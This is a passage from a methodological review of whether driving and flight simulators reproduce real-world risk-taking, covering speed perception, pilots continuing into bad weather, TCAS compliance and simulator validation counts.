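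The choice of scenario probably matters more. Ouimet and colleagues compared speed in the simulator with speed on the road, whereas Groeger and Murphy compared on-road faults in areas like signaling and overtaking with simulator tasks such as sounding the horn when the car ahead braked. Most of their seven tasks correlated little with one another, even within the same simulator. An overall score therefore depends heavily on which tasks the researchers include, and a different selection could rank the same drivers differently.

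Choosing the tasks that best match the road results can make a simulator look more valid than it is. Kotilainen (2014), in *Driving Simulator Validity and Driver Behavior*, reports that a set of simulator measures explained 64 percent of the differences in the quality of people's driving on the road. But the sample was very small and there were many measures to choose from, so some would have matched by chance. De Winter guarded against this by predicting each learner's test result from an equation fitted to the other learners. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.24 without this check and 0.18 with it, though the second equation also left out the date of the first simulator lesson. In a very small sample, the drop could be much larger.

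Unreliable tests, small samples and mismatched tasks could together explain most of the weak correlations for driving skill. But this doesn't show that simulators can identify people who take risks, because apart from Ouimet and colleagues' work on speed, these studies hardly measured risk-taking on the road. Correcting for unreliability also doesn't help an employer, who has to make decisions with the actual simulator score.

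De Winter recommends comparing simulator results with driving that researchers record unobtrusively. The recordings of unaccompanied trips in The Hague could have been used for this, but they covered only 16 drivers, so even a correlation of 0.5 would have had a confidence interval from about 0 to 0.8. Estimating a correlation of 0.3 to within 0.1 would take roughly 320 drivers.

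## Pilots' risk-taking in flight simulators and in the air

Researchers can often run a safe version of a driving task on a real road, but this is much harder to do for flying into cloud or low over a runway. Many studies of pilots' risk-taking therefore include no real flight. Radar and onboard recorders provide data on a few dangerous decisions made during ordinary flights, but usually not by the same pilots who were tested in simulators.

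Airlines use full-flight simulators mainly to train and check pilots. *The Limits of Realism* (Darby, 2011) reviews a book on simulation in aviation training whose editors say much of commercial pilots' training relies on full-motion simulators. According to one chapter of the book, a highly realistic picture helps pilots prepare for defined events with rehearsed procedures, but has no particular advantage for ambiguous situations under time pressure. Evidence about training mostly concerns performance, in Evans's sense, so it is a poor guide to the risks pilots choose to take.

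Simulator checks come closer to measuring risk-taking because examiners also grade decisions. PsyPost's *Cognitive reflection linked to better decisions in aviation emergencies* describes an experiment in which airline pilots faced an engine failure and a loss of instruments in a full-motion simulator. They had to decide whether to continue, divert or turn back, and trained examiners graded them. The examiner's presence encourages caution, as in a driving test, whereas pilots on an ordinary flight have a schedule to keep. Good decisions during a check therefore show that pilots know what to do, but they are weaker evidence of what pilots do on ordinary flights.

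### Flying on into bad weather

Pilots who fly under visual flight rules need enough visibility to see the ground and other aircraft. If they continue into cloud or thick haze without instrument training, they can lose control or hit the ground. Wiegmann and Goh (2000), in *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather*, report that such flights accounted for 2.5 percent of more than 14,000 accidents in US general aviation (private and other non-airline flying) between 1990 and 1997. But 75 percent of these accidents were fatal, compared with 18 percent of the others.

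Wiegmann and Goh had 32 pilots from the University of Illinois fly a simulated trip of about 85 nautical miles (157 km). Twenty of them were still students. The simulator was a desktop computer with a 22-inch monitor, a control yoke and rudder pedals. After about 45 minutes, visibility dropped from 5 miles to 2 and the cloud base fell from 5,000 to 1,500 feet, so conditions no longer met the legal minimum for visual flight. Pilots who wanted to divert had to flip a switch within five minutes. Twenty-two of the 32 pilots (69 percent) flew on.

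This is a poor estimate of how often pilots fly on in reality. With 32 pilots, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 82 percent. At the planned speed, pilots covered about 7 nautical miles within the five-minute limit, so someone who would have turned back after 10 miles counted as having flown on. Accident records can't supply the real rate either, because they leave out pilots who turned back and those who flew on and landed safely.

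Wiegmann and Goh say the simulation successfully identified pilots who would fly on. From pilots' visibility estimates and their ratings of their own skill and risk-taking, they could predict 87 percent of the decisions, compared with 69 percent if they had predicted that every pilot would fly on. The 87 percent is probably too high, because they selected the predictors and tested them on the same 32 pilots. The pilots also made these decisions in the simulator, so the result doesn't show that the same people would fly on in an aircraft.

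The pilots' visibility estimates best predicted whether they continued or diverted. Those who continued overestimated visibility by 1.4 miles on average, while the average estimate of those who diverted was correct. Many of the pilots who continued may therefore not have realized that the weather was below the legal minimum. If so, the display could strongly influence the result, since simulated haze may look thinner or thicker on a monitor than real haze does through a windshield. However, the pilots gave their estimates after the flight, when those who had continued may have wanted to justify their decision.

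*The Role of Situation Assessment and Flight Experience in Pilots' Decisions* (Wiegmann, Goh and O'Hare, 2002) reports a later simulator experiment in which bad weather began either early or late in the flight. Pilots who met it early flew on for longer before diverting than pilots who met it late, and were more optimistic about the weather. Pilots with more experience turned back sooner. The researchers concluded that pilots may fly on at least partly because they misjudge the weather, rather than because they have already put time and effort into the trip.

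That conclusion depends on the simulator's relative validity for the effect of the weather's timing. On a real flight, a pilot who has nearly arrived may be reluctant to turn back because someone is waiting or a hotel would cost money. A participant in an experiment has much less at stake, so the effect could be absent in a simulator even if it's strong in real life. Wiegmann and Goh noted a similar problem in their own experiment. They suggested that the pressures they had asked pilots about, such as returning a hired aircraft on time, weren't real enough for valid answers.

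A simulator therefore removes reasons to press on as well as the danger of doing so, and we can't assume that the resulting errors cancel out. Some researchers try to recreate this pressure. In *An analysis of a pilot's adherence to their personal weather minimums*, 112 instrument-rated pilots flew a simulated approach in very poor visibility with a passenger who was secretly working for the researchers. The experiment tested whether pressures such as getting a passenger to a meeting on time would make pilots break their own weather limits. Adding pressure may bring a simulated flight closer to a real one, but researchers can establish how much to add only by comparing simulated flights with real ones.

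### Choosing how low to fly

Other researchers measure risk-taking by height, which a simulator records continuously. *Understanding Risk-Taking Propensity* (Ebrahim, Molesworth and Molloy, 2023) describes an experiment in which 17 pilots flew a low-level task. According to the magazine article *As you do* in Flight Safety Australia, the pilots played a new employee who had to fly to Bathurst in New South Wales, inspect an unsealed runway and return. The weather was clear and the aircraft had no faults. Nobody told the pilots that their height over the runway would be used to measure risk-taking. The legal minimum over unpopulated areas was 500 feet (about 150 meters).

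Unexpectedly, the pilots whose questionnaire answers rated them as more prone to risk and more open to new experiences flew higher, which was safer by this measure. Together, the two scores accounted for 64 percent of the differences in flying height between pilots.

Ebrahim suggests that there are two kinds of risk-taker, impetuous people who give little thought to harm and calculative people who take risks but limit the danger. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly, and the 64 percent is probably too high. The pilots filled in seven questionnaires, some of which produced several scores. In a sample of 17, even two scores unrelated to height would account for about 12 percent of the differences in height on average, and the best two out of a dozen would account for much more.

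The two accounts of the experiment also describe the measure differently. Ebrahim and colleagues' conference abstract gives it as the lowest height that a pilot reached, while the magazine reports average height. The two measures can rank pilots in opposite orders. For example, a pilot who spends nine minutes at 700 feet and one minute at 300 has a higher average (660 feet) than a pilot who spends all ten minutes at 500, but only the first breaks the legal limit.

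Flying low is also not necessarily reckless in this task. The employer wants to know the state of the runway, and a lower pass gives a better view, so a conscientious pilot might fly lower than a careless one. A commenter on the magazine article argued that airspeed matters more, because the wrong speed can be fatal, while any height from 100 to 500 feet is about equally safe. The article lists power lines among the hazards in aviation accidents, which is a good reason to doubt the claim about height, but the objection about speed is fair.

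A larger problem is that the experiment included no real flights, so it can't show whether the questionnaire or the simulator is misleading. If pilots who score as risk-prone also fly higher on real inspections, the simulator ranks them correctly and the questionnaire doesn't measure what it appears to. If they fly lower, the simulator ranks pilots in reverse order.

Other work on low flying has the same gap. *Experiential training and risk management behaviour*, a thesis on pilot training, explicitly assumes that performance in low-flying tasks reflects how pilots manage risk. *Improving pilots' risk assessment skills in low-flying operations* (2006) reports that pilots who had encountered hazards in a simulator put the aircraft at less risk on a later flight, but that flight was also simulated.

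### What questionnaires predict

If a simulator measures a general willingness to take risks, pilots who take one kind of risk should tend to take others. In *Predicting Pilots' Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Molesworth and Chang combined four measures from a simulated flight: minimum height, running out of fuel, distance from the start of the runway at landing, and touchdown speed. The four had a reliability of 0.68, which implies an average correlation of about 0.35, so the pilots who flew lowest were often not the ones who took the most risk with fuel. The two landing measures may also reflect skill as much as choice.

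Molesworth and Chang tested 35 pilots and got usable flight data from 32. They compared risk-taking in the simulator with 19 other variables and found two significant correlations, when chance alone would produce about one. The stronger correlation (0.42) was with a reaction-time test of whether pilots associate low flying with pleasant or unpleasant words. Pilots who seemed to prefer low flying took more risks.

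The other correlation (0.35) is harder to interpret. Pilots who flew more riskily apparently rated everyday situations as *more* risky, which Molesworth and Chang describe as judging them accurately. They also cite work by Hunter that compared similar scales with hazardous events that pilots said they had experienced, such as stalling or flying into cloud by accident. In Hunter's work, pilots who perceived more risk reported slightly fewer events (correlations of −0.17 and −0.12). The scales concerned different situations, so the change of direction doesn't prove that the simulator ranks pilots wrongly, but it doesn't support the idea that the ranking is correct either.

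Hunter's correlations are also very weak. The largest that Molesworth and Chang cite is 0.21, between self-confidence and hazardous events, so self-confidence accounts for about 4 percent of the variance in hazardous events. We should expect a weak relationship if most incidents depend on luck and on how much people fly. Pilots may also forget or hide incidents, so even these reports from real flights are an imperfect standard.

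Reaction-time tests look somewhat more promising because they are harder to fake than questionnaires. In *Implicit perceptions of risk and anxiety*, 23 pilots took a test of how strongly they associated bad weather with risk. Those who had been in more hazardous weather events associated the two less strongly. Together with Molesworth and Chang's result, this suggests that unspoken attitudes are related both to simulated risk-taking and to reported events on real flights. But the two studies tested different pilots and different attitudes, and pilots who survive several encounters with bad weather may learn to fear it less.

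Other results depend on the task. Drinkwater and Molesworth (2011), in *Examining the Validity of Traditional Risky Flight Behavioral Measures*, point out that researchers usually test their scales against a single simulated flight with a constant level of risk. When Drinkwater and Molesworth used several risky activities instead, only risk perception was a reliable predictor. Drinkwater, in *The link between attitude, risk perception, experience and behaviour*, likewise found that flight experience did not seem to influence how pilots managed risk in a simulator. In the bad-weather experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues, however, more experienced pilots turned back sooner. Drinkwater's sample contained no airline pilots, so it covered a limited range of experience. Still, the effect of experience on pilots' caution seems to vary between simulated tasks.

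In a systematic review, Ebrahim, Molesworth and Molloy (2022) found 16 articles from 1985 to 2021 that related characteristics of individual pilots to risky flying. Only three measured behavior in flight or in a simulator. The most common method was to ask pilots what they would do in a given situation. No characteristic reliably predicted risky flying, but this may be due as much to the outcome measures as to the characteristics. If pilots are bad at predicting their own behavior, even a good risk scale will appear not to predict risky flying.

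### Collision warnings

Collision warnings allow a closer comparison between simulators and real flights, because pilots respond to the same kind of instruction in both. Airliners carry a system called TCAS that tracks nearby aircraft. If a collision threatens, it issues a resolution advisory, which may tell pilots to climb, descend or level off. Pilots should follow it promptly, even if they are busy with something else.

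*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 12 months of radar data from core European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours and 1,176 initial collision-avoidance advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. The share of advisories that pilots followed correctly depended on the advisory's type and length and on the scoring method, and was about a third in the worst cases. Airline pilots generally did better than cargo, military and business-jet pilots. Compliance improved safety by increasing the vertical distance between aircraft as they passed.

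The simulator figures come from Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*. Airline pilots flew in simulated traffic arriving at Dallas-Fort Worth, with an air traffic controller directing them, and the researchers urged them to use their best judgment. There are also pilots' own accounts of real flights in EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries by Europe's air-traffic organization and the airlines' trade association. The main results are:

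| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pritchett and Fleming, simulator | Runs with full compliance | 68% |
| Pritchett and Fleming, simulator | Average share of the advisory's duration in compliance | 96.6% |
| EUROCONTROL and IATA, survey | Advisories that pilots did not follow | 15% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, radar | Advisories followed correctly, in the worst cases | About 33% |

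These figures measure different things, so they don't show that pilots comply about twice as often in a simulator as in the air. Even within the simulator study, one measure of compliance is much higher than the other. A pilot who follows a 30-second advisory for 28 seconds complies for 93 percent of the time, but does not comply fully. Pilots in the survey may have counted a slow or weak response as following the advisory, while the radar study scored it as incorrect.

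The radar scores also depend on when the researchers checked the aircraft. One of their two methods compared its vertical speed with a fixed requirement, starting 8 seconds after the advisory. But the standard model of a pilot's response includes 5 seconds to react, and an aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who responded exactly as modeled would therefore reach that rate 0.1 seconds too late to pass the check at 8 seconds. Radar data updates only every 4 seconds, which adds uncertainty.

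Scoring alone probably doesn't explain the poor compliance, though. Michalski and Drozdowski's other method allowed for pilots' reaction time and for the limits on how quickly an aircraft should change its vertical speed. They also checked compliance after 12 seconds, and after 16 with the first method. Pilots complied better with some types of advisory when the advisory lasted longer, but they often failed to correctly follow instructions to climb or descend, however long the instructions lasted.

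Surprise is one likely reason for a real difference. The radar study recorded 1,256 initial advisories in about nine million flight hours, roughly one per 7,200 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every nine years. A pilot in an experiment on collision warnings may get several in a day and soon learn to expect them. EUROCONTROL and IATA recommend regular simulator training with realistic scenarios and no advance warning, which makes sense if pilots respond better to advisories they expect.

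The simulator may also remove some of the reasons pilots have for ignoring an advisory. The main reason in the survey, given for 45 percent of the cases, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft. A pilot who can see it may feel able to avoid it without help. Whether pilots can see it in a simulator depends on how well the display shows distant aircraft. But asking pilots to use their best judgment may have made them more willing to depart from the advisory than they would be at work.

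If compliance really is higher in the simulator, pilots behave more safely there than in the air, although the lack of danger would suggest the opposite. The simulator participants were all airline pilots, who also complied more than other groups in the radar data, so the choice of participants could account for part of the difference. The radar study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference is due to surprise, a view of the other aircraft or other factors.

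Researchers have used simulators more to compare conditions than to estimate levels of risky behavior. Pritchett and Fleming found that training improved compliance but changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. *Training pilots for collision avoidance* reports that training increased compliance when pilots received conflicting information from TCAS and air traffic control. An earlier simulator study, *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997), found that pilots agreed more with an alerting system when its commands were consistent with what their display showed.

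These results are useful for designing training and displays, but they establish relative validity only if the same changes have similar effects on real flights. The ranking can also depend on the measure. In Pritchett and Fleming's simulator, an automated response to advisories increased full compliance overall, but greatly reduced the percentage of compliance for one type of advisory, which requires the aircraft to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. A comparison with radar data could therefore show agreement on one measure and disagreement on the other.

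### Whether the pattern from driving applies to pilots

This evidence does not establish that flight simulators rank risky behavior correctly but get the level wrong. The collision figures suggest a difference in level, but the measures are too different to estimate its size or even be sure of its direction. The bad-weather and runway experiments compare pilots or conditions only within a simulator, so they can't show whether the same ranking holds in real flight. People who apply this common summary to pilots are mostly relying on research on drivers, where the evidence is mixed.

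Airline pilots might behave differently from drivers in a simulator because they train in simulators throughout their careers, while most drivers never use one. They may treat a simulated emergency much as they would a real one, but they also associate simulators with examinations, which could make them unusually careful. These habits probably have less effect on student pilots at a desktop computer, so results from one group of pilots may not apply to the other.

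Researchers could test the pattern without endangering anyone by using flight data monitoring, in which airlines routinely analyze recordings from their aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski's first scoring method follows guidance written for such recordings. An airline could apply the same rule to simulator sessions and ordinary flights, then check whether compliance is at the same level in both and whether a new training course improves it by the same amount.

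Real advisories are rare, which limits what such a comparison could show. Suppose an airline has 1,000 pilots who each fly 800 hours a year, with two pilots on every flight. At the European rate, it would record about 56 advisories a year. If pilots followed 68 percent of them correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 12 percentage points in each direction after one year and between 5 and 6 points after five. The five-year figure would be precise enough for a useful comparison between groups. But most pilots would have had at most one advisory by then, so the airline still couldn't tell whether the pilots who ignore advisories in the simulator are the ones who ignore them in the air.

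Unstable approaches, in which an aircraft nears the runway too fast, too high or badly lined up, would be better for comparing individual pilots because they happen much more often. Airlines generally require pilots to abandon such a landing and go around for another attempt. Flight recorders capture every approach and whether the pilot went around, so an airline could compare how often each pilot goes around after an unstable approach in the simulator and on real flights. The simulated approaches would have to become unstable without warning during an otherwise routine session, because pilots who know an examiner is checking whether they go around will almost certainly do so.

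## Why risk levels in a simulator differ from real ones

People in a simulator may drive too fast or leave too little room for perceptual, motivational or procedural reasons. Researchers often blame the lack of danger, since a simulated crash hurts nobody. If motivation is the cause, the errors should shrink when a crash carries a penalty. People may also misjudge speed and distance, for example because the simulated road seems to pass slowly. Those errors should shrink with a better picture or a speedometer. Finally, taking part in an experiment may change how people drive, and the results may depend on who watches, how much practice participants get and who drops out with simulator sickness. If so, changing the procedure should change the results even if the picture and the penalty for crashing stay the same.

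### Judging speed

Drivers can misjudge their speed in real cars too, so misjudgment explains a difference between the settings only if it is larger in one of them. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of freeway curve characteristics on drivers' speed perception accuracy*, express the error as a percentage of the actual speed:

D = (perceived speed − actual speed) / actual speed × 100%

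Suppose a driver without a speedometer wants to go 90 km/h. If the driver underestimates speed by 10 percent in both a car and a simulator, they will go 100 km/h in both, because 100 feels like 90. If they underestimate it by 20 percent in the simulator, they will go 112.5 km/h there.

Xu and colleagues had 18 people drive six freeway curves in China and virtual copies of them in a moving-base simulator. They covered the dashboard and asked the drivers at several points to estimate their speed. After using the real drives to check the simulator, they tested 25 curve designs in the simulator alone. Drivers underestimated their speed on curves, most of all where the straight road begins to bend. If the check was sound, people make similar mistakes in real cars, so the simulator is not the cause of the underestimation.

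Hussain, Alhajyaseen and colleagues (2019), in *Speed Perception and Actual Speed in a Driving Simulator and Real-world*, tested what happens when drivers can see a speedometer. They recruited 41 volunteers in Qatar to drive a real car on two roads in Doha and a fixed-base simulator with a 135-degree picture. An experimenter asked the drivers to reach 50, 70, 80 or 100 km/h and to say when they thought they had done so, first with the speedometer hidden and then with it visible. The average speeds of the 35 people in the analysis were:

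| Requested speed (km/h) | Car, hidden | Simulator, hidden | Car, visible | Simulator, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53.5 | 57.4 | 48.6 | 51.8 |
| 70 | 68.7 | 71.8 | 66.8 | 69.5 |
| 80 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 79.3 |
| 100 | 94.0 | 96.7 | 94.4 | 98.0 |

Showing drivers the speedometer did not close the gap between their speeds in the simulator and the car, but it made the gap vary less from driver to driver. Averaged over the four requested speeds, people drove about 2.2 km/h faster in the simulator than in the car with the speedometer hidden, and about 2.8 km/h faster with it visible. With the speedometer hidden, one driver who was aiming for 100 km/h went 39 km/h slower in the simulator than in the car, and another went 34 km/h faster. With it visible, the largest differences at that speed were about 15 km/h in either direction.

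Misperception can hardly explain the gap that remained when drivers only had to read the speedometer. A more likely cause is that car speedometers tend to read high, while Hussain and colleagues measured the car's true speed by GPS. A reading about 4 percent too high would produce a gap of roughly this size.

Hussain and colleagues claim absolute validity at all four speeds with the speedometer hidden, but only at 80 km/h with it visible. At 50 km/h, they count a 3.9 km/h gap between simulator and road as a match when the speedometer is hidden, but a 3.2 km/h gap as a mismatch when it is visible. The larger gap passed the test only because individual results varied more with the speedometer hidden.

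In a second experiment, Hussain and colleagues let people choose their own speed. They compared the speeds of 59 people driving a simulated copy of Doha's Corniche road with those of nearly 148,000 vehicles recorded by tubes laid across the real road. Average speeds at the four measuring points were 78 to 83 km/h in the simulator and 66 to 71 km/h on the road, about 11 to 12 km/h faster in the simulator at each point.

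Hussain and colleagues suggest that people drove faster in the simulator because they underestimated their speed. But in their first experiment, people who aimed for a given speed in the same simulator were only 2 or 3 km/h faster than in a car. Most of the difference on the Corniche may therefore reflect the speeds people chose, as the motivational account predicts. However, the two experiments used different drivers and roads, which weakens this inference. The traffic data were also two to four years older than the simulator data, and the road layout and traffic may have changed in that time.

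Speeds on the Corniche varied less in the simulator than on the real road, which suggests that people in general drove somewhat faster, not that a few of them raced. This does not fit well with the idea that a simulator mainly lets reckless people drive as they like.

A badly adjusted picture can cause a much larger error. *Impact of the geometric field of view on drivers' speed perception* (2020) compared pictures that showed 60 and 135 degrees of the virtual world. With 60 degrees, drivers underestimated their speed much more. With 135, they drove more as they would on a real road. On screens that fill 135 degrees of the driver's view, 60 degrees of scenery stretches to more than twice its proper width. The picture looks magnified and leaves out the scenery at the sides, which normally appears to move fastest. The paper recommends matching the angle of the virtual world to the angle that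 the screens fill. A narrow screen can also meet this recommendation, so the 60-degree picture in Llorca and Farah's overtaking study may not have the same fault.

Misjudged speed could also explain why simulators often rank conditions correctly but get the levels wrong. Knapper and colleagues conclude from two earlier studies that drivers may not be able to estimate or reproduce an absolute speed correctly, but can tell faster driving from slower. If so, drivers in a simulator could slow down for a sharper curve or a lower speed limit and still drive too fast throughout, even if they were as careful as on a real road.

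### Missing motion

There is less direct evidence about motion. *Driving simulator validity* reports signs that a moving base, and possibly a sharper picture, might increase validity for some uses. Knapper and colleagues also see a possible slight advantage for moving bases in the 16 speed studies they list.

The verdicts in their list give little support for that advantage. Nine of the 11 studies with fixed-base simulators found relative validity. Of the five with moving bases, two found it, two did not, and one had no clear verdict. These counts don't show that motion makes simulators worse, because one of the two studies that did not find validity was the sleepiness study, which may have been a harder test than most. To isolate the effect of motion, researchers would have to switch it on and off in the same simulator and compare both versions with real driving.

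British trials on a test track offer some indirect evidence. Forty-seven people drove on the track and in a simulated copy of it, for two half-hour sessions in each. They estimated and held speeds with and without a speedometer, kept in lane, followed at a set distance and braked to a marked position. Most of the effects found on the track also appeared in the simulator, but drivers differed more from one another in the simulator. A visual distraction also disrupted steering more in the simulator, where steering was already harder. Drivers found the simulator most demanding in curves and when they tried to brake smoothly, both tasks in which a driver in a real car feels pushed sideways or forward.

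A test track has little of the danger of ordinary traffic, so the lack of danger in a simulator probably doesn't explain these differences. The simulator's missing motion and the feel of its controls are better explanations.

### Nothing to lose

Evans rejects simulators, however realistic they look and feel, because they lack danger. He is right if danger restrains drivers. Knapper and colleagues cite him on this point and name Farber (1999) as another critic of simulators' validity.

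Farber was commenting on an experiment in which the absence of real danger could easily affect the result. In *Driver behavior in a emergency situation in the automated highway system*, De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues had 20 people drive a normal and an automated car in a simulator. In some conditions, the automated car followed another in a platoon, a line of closely spaced cars, at a distance of 1 second or 0.25 seconds (about 7 meters at 100 km/h). In an emergency test, the automation failed, and drivers had to take over to avoid coming within 10 centimeters of the car ahead.

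The researchers wanted to know whether people rely too much on automation. But a driver who does nothing may trust the system or may know that a simulated collision is harmless, and the recorded behavior is the same either way. The researchers also recorded heart rate, which could help distinguish these explanations, since someone who feels threatened is likely to have a faster pulse.

*Reply to Comments on "Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation in the Automated Highway System"* (de Waard et al., 1999) discusses using a simulator to study how drivers respond to automated highways, and whether they can take back control when the system misses an unexpected event. Researchers need a simulator for this because they couldn't ethically stage such a failure on a real road, but that doesn't show that people behave realistically in the simulator.

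Some evidence suggests that people respond emotionally to simulated danger. In an early British simulator, people sat in a modified car body and watched a color film of a test route. They rated the route's risks much as people did while driving it in their own cars. Changes in their skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, were also typical of real driving. But because they only watched, the results concern how they perceived danger, not how much of it they would accept.

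Näätänen and Summala's 1974 zero-risk theory also challenges Evans's argument. It holds that motives such as reaching a destination push people to drive faster, but that people normally drive so that they feel no risk of an accident. If fear plays little part in ordinary driving, removing the danger should change such driving very little. In *The zero-risk theory and overtaking decisions*, Summala and Näätänen add that the threshold at which drivers feel fear shifts with experience. Driving becomes a habit, and people leave safety margins that are too short and make dangerous maneuvers. Someone who overtakes out of habit on a real road might well do the same in a simulator.

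Lewis-Evans (2012), in *Testing Models of Driver Behaviour*, provides evidence for such a threshold. In one experiment, people drove a simulator on two roads at nine set speeds, in random order, and rated how risky each drive felt. Their ratings stayed low up to about 50 km/h on a residential road and about 110 km/h on a divided highway, and then rose. When people could choose their speed, they tended to drive just below the point where the ratings began to rise. In another experiment, people followed a car at 50 km/h, and the risk they felt began to rise when the following distance fell to about 2 seconds, or 28 meters.

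Lewis-Evans also found signs that habit controls speed. He asked people to hold speeds up to 30 km/h above or below the one they preferred, with and without mental arithmetic. People driving more slowly than they preferred tended to speed up when they had to do arithmetic, even though they rated the drive as harder and riskier with it. Lewis-Evans argues that the arithmetic took up the attention they needed to hold an unusual speed, so habit controlled their speed instead.

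These experiments support zero-risk theory, but they can't show that simulators produce realistic levels of risk-taking, because all of them took place in a simulator. The threshold at which people begin to feel at risk may differ between settings. Suppose it is 100 km/h on a real highway and 110 km/h in a simulator, where people feel less vibration and know that they can't get hurt. Someone who always stays just below the threshold would drive about 10 km/h faster in the simulator and feel no risk in either setting. The theory is therefore a good argument that simulators can be used to study risk-taking, but a weak argument that they reproduce its real level. It also gives less reason to trust simulator results for maneuvers that frighten people on a real road, such as pulling out to overtake when a truck is approaching.

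### Adding penalties and rewards

Researchers could test the motivational account directly by adding a loss to the simulator, most easily money, and checking whether people then drive more like they do on the road. In one experiment, 24 people drove four ten-minute sessions in which they paid fines for speeding and lost either 50 cents or two dollars if they caused a crash. The experiment had no real-road comparison, so it can test whether the size of the penalty affects how people drive, but not whether either penalty makes them drive realistically.

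Penalties also cover only half of the decision, because drivers take risks to gain something, such as time. Suppose that someone overtakes only if the expected gain is greater than the expected loss:

B > p × L

Here, B is the value of the time saved, L is the loss from a crash and p is the probability of a crash. The driver accepts any probability below B/L. If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as the time saved is good, the limit is 1 in 10,000.

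As with the simulated flights into bad weather, both the gain and the loss are smaller in a simulator. If the gain shrinks to a tenth and the loss to a hundredth, the limit rises to 1 in 1,000, and the driver becomes bolder. If the gain shrinks to a hundredth and the loss to a tenth, the limit falls to 1 in 100,000, and the driver becomes more cautious. In this second case, a penalty for crashing would make the driver's behavior even less realistic.

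Drivers don't calculate like this, and according to zero-risk theory they mostly don't weigh the risk of a crash at all. But the theory also includes the motives that push drivers to go faster, and a simulator weakens those motives. A motivational account that includes gains can therefore explain why people take either more or less risk in a simulator than in reality. It can also explain almost any result after the fact, so researchers can test it only by varying both the gain and the loss. The experiment in which pilots carried a passenger with a meeting to attend varied the gain, which is less common, by giving the pilots a reason to press on.

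### Observation, practice and sickness

Knapper and colleagues mention two procedural problems besides observation. Many drivers are not used to a simulator, and drivers who feel sick may drop out, which can leave an unrepresentative sample.

Dropouts from simulator sickness can't explain much of the difference between simulated and real speeds on the Corniche. Three of the 65 people who drove the simulated road were too sick to finish. Even if those three had averaged 20 km/h less than the 59 people in the analysis, including them would have lowered the average speed by only about 1 km/h. The bias could be larger in a medication study if the drug makes people more prone to simulator sickness and the people it impairs most drop out.

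Being observed can't explain why people drove faster in the simulator either. Only the simulator drivers knew that researchers were recording them, which should have slowed them down. If it did, the measured difference understates how much faster unobserved drivers would have gone in the simulator than on the road. In the experiment with requested speeds, an experimenter sat with the driver in both settings, so any effect of observation may have largely canceled out.

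Unfamiliarity with the simulator is harder to rule out. In the experiment with requested speeds, participants practiced in the simulator beforehand, and their average speed did not differ significantly between the first and second drives (p = 0.09). But two short drives can't show how people would behave after several hours of practice.

Researchers can also remove risk-taking from their data by excluding the people who show it. Hussain and colleagues excluded two of their 41 volunteers as outliers. Both had exceeded the speed limit and received a warning. Excluding them is defensible in a study of speed perception, but in a study of speeding it would remove the people of most interest.

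The way researchers measure felt risk can change the results. Fuller and colleagues found that felt risk rose steadily with speed, but Lewis-Evans later found a threshold. Fuller's participants watched videos in order of increasing speed, while Lewis-Evans's drove a simulator at speeds in random order. Because the experiments differed in both respects, we can't tell whether the driving or the random order produced the threshold.

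### Errors in both directions

The lack of physical danger can't be the only reason that risk levels in a simulator differ from real ones, because people don't always take more risks in simulators. It could explain the higher speeds on the Corniche and the shorter critical gaps that Llorca and Farah found for overtaking, but not the slower driving in the Monash simulator or the overcautious pedestrians in Schneider and colleagues' headset experiment.

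The perceptual account explains these reversals better, because a simulator's display can make cars look closer or further away than they are, and the error can differ between simulators. But it doesn't explain some large errors, such as the higher speeds on the simulated city street in The Hague, where drivers could read their speed from a speedometer in both the simulator and the real car. Procedure can also shift results in either direction, as the choice of gaps in the simulated traffic may have done in the overtaking and lane-changing studies.

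A combination of causes fits the evidence best, and several may operate on the same drive. For example, Bittner and colleagues' drivers were too fast on easy curves and too slow on difficult ones. On an easy curve, people could go faster because there is no danger or because the road seems to pass slowly. On a difficult curve, they have to judge how fast the car can go, and they may slow down to be safe if the simulator reproduces only part of the sideways force they use to judge this.

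However, Bella suggests that drivers also underestimate their speed when they feel no sideways force, so the missing cue might raise speeds on one curve and lower them on another.

An experiment could separate some of these causes by having the same people choose their own speed on a real road and in a simulated copy. In the simulator, researchers would vary whether drivers could see the speedometer and whether they were paid for arriving early and penalized for crashing. If seeing the speedometer brought their speeds closer to those on the road, misperception of speed would be a likely cause. If the payment and penalty had that effect, motivation would be a likely cause. If neither did, researchers could change the amount of practice or let people drive unobserved.

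## What the reviews found and how validity should be tested

Several researchers have reviewed the validation studies and counted how many simulators passed. Their counts give some support to the common view that simulators rank conditions correctly but get absolute levels wrong. However, most of the studies they counted used a statistical test that can't establish relative or absolute validity.

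### The counts

The largest review, *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, 2019), covers 44 studies that directly compared simulated driving with driving a real vehicle. The simulators achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of these studies and neither in about a third. Wynne and colleagues found no straightforward relationship between a simulator's fidelity and its validity.

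Mullen, Charlton, Devlin and Bédard (2011) had earlier reviewed 33 studies. According to Groeger and Murphy, only six showed absolute validity: three for speed and one each for physiological responses, hazard ratings and brake reaction time. Most of the 33 reported some form of relative validity, usually a correlation. Mullen and colleagues considered this sufficient for most research, training and assessment, but also advised researchers to validate each simulator for the group of drivers they are studying. If researchers need to do that, the number of earlier studies that found validity is of limited help to them.

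Knapper and colleagues list 16 studies of speed and give a verdict on each. Their verdicts add up as follows:

| | Yes | Partly | No | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute validity | 1 | 2 | 13 | 0 |
| Relative validity | 11 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

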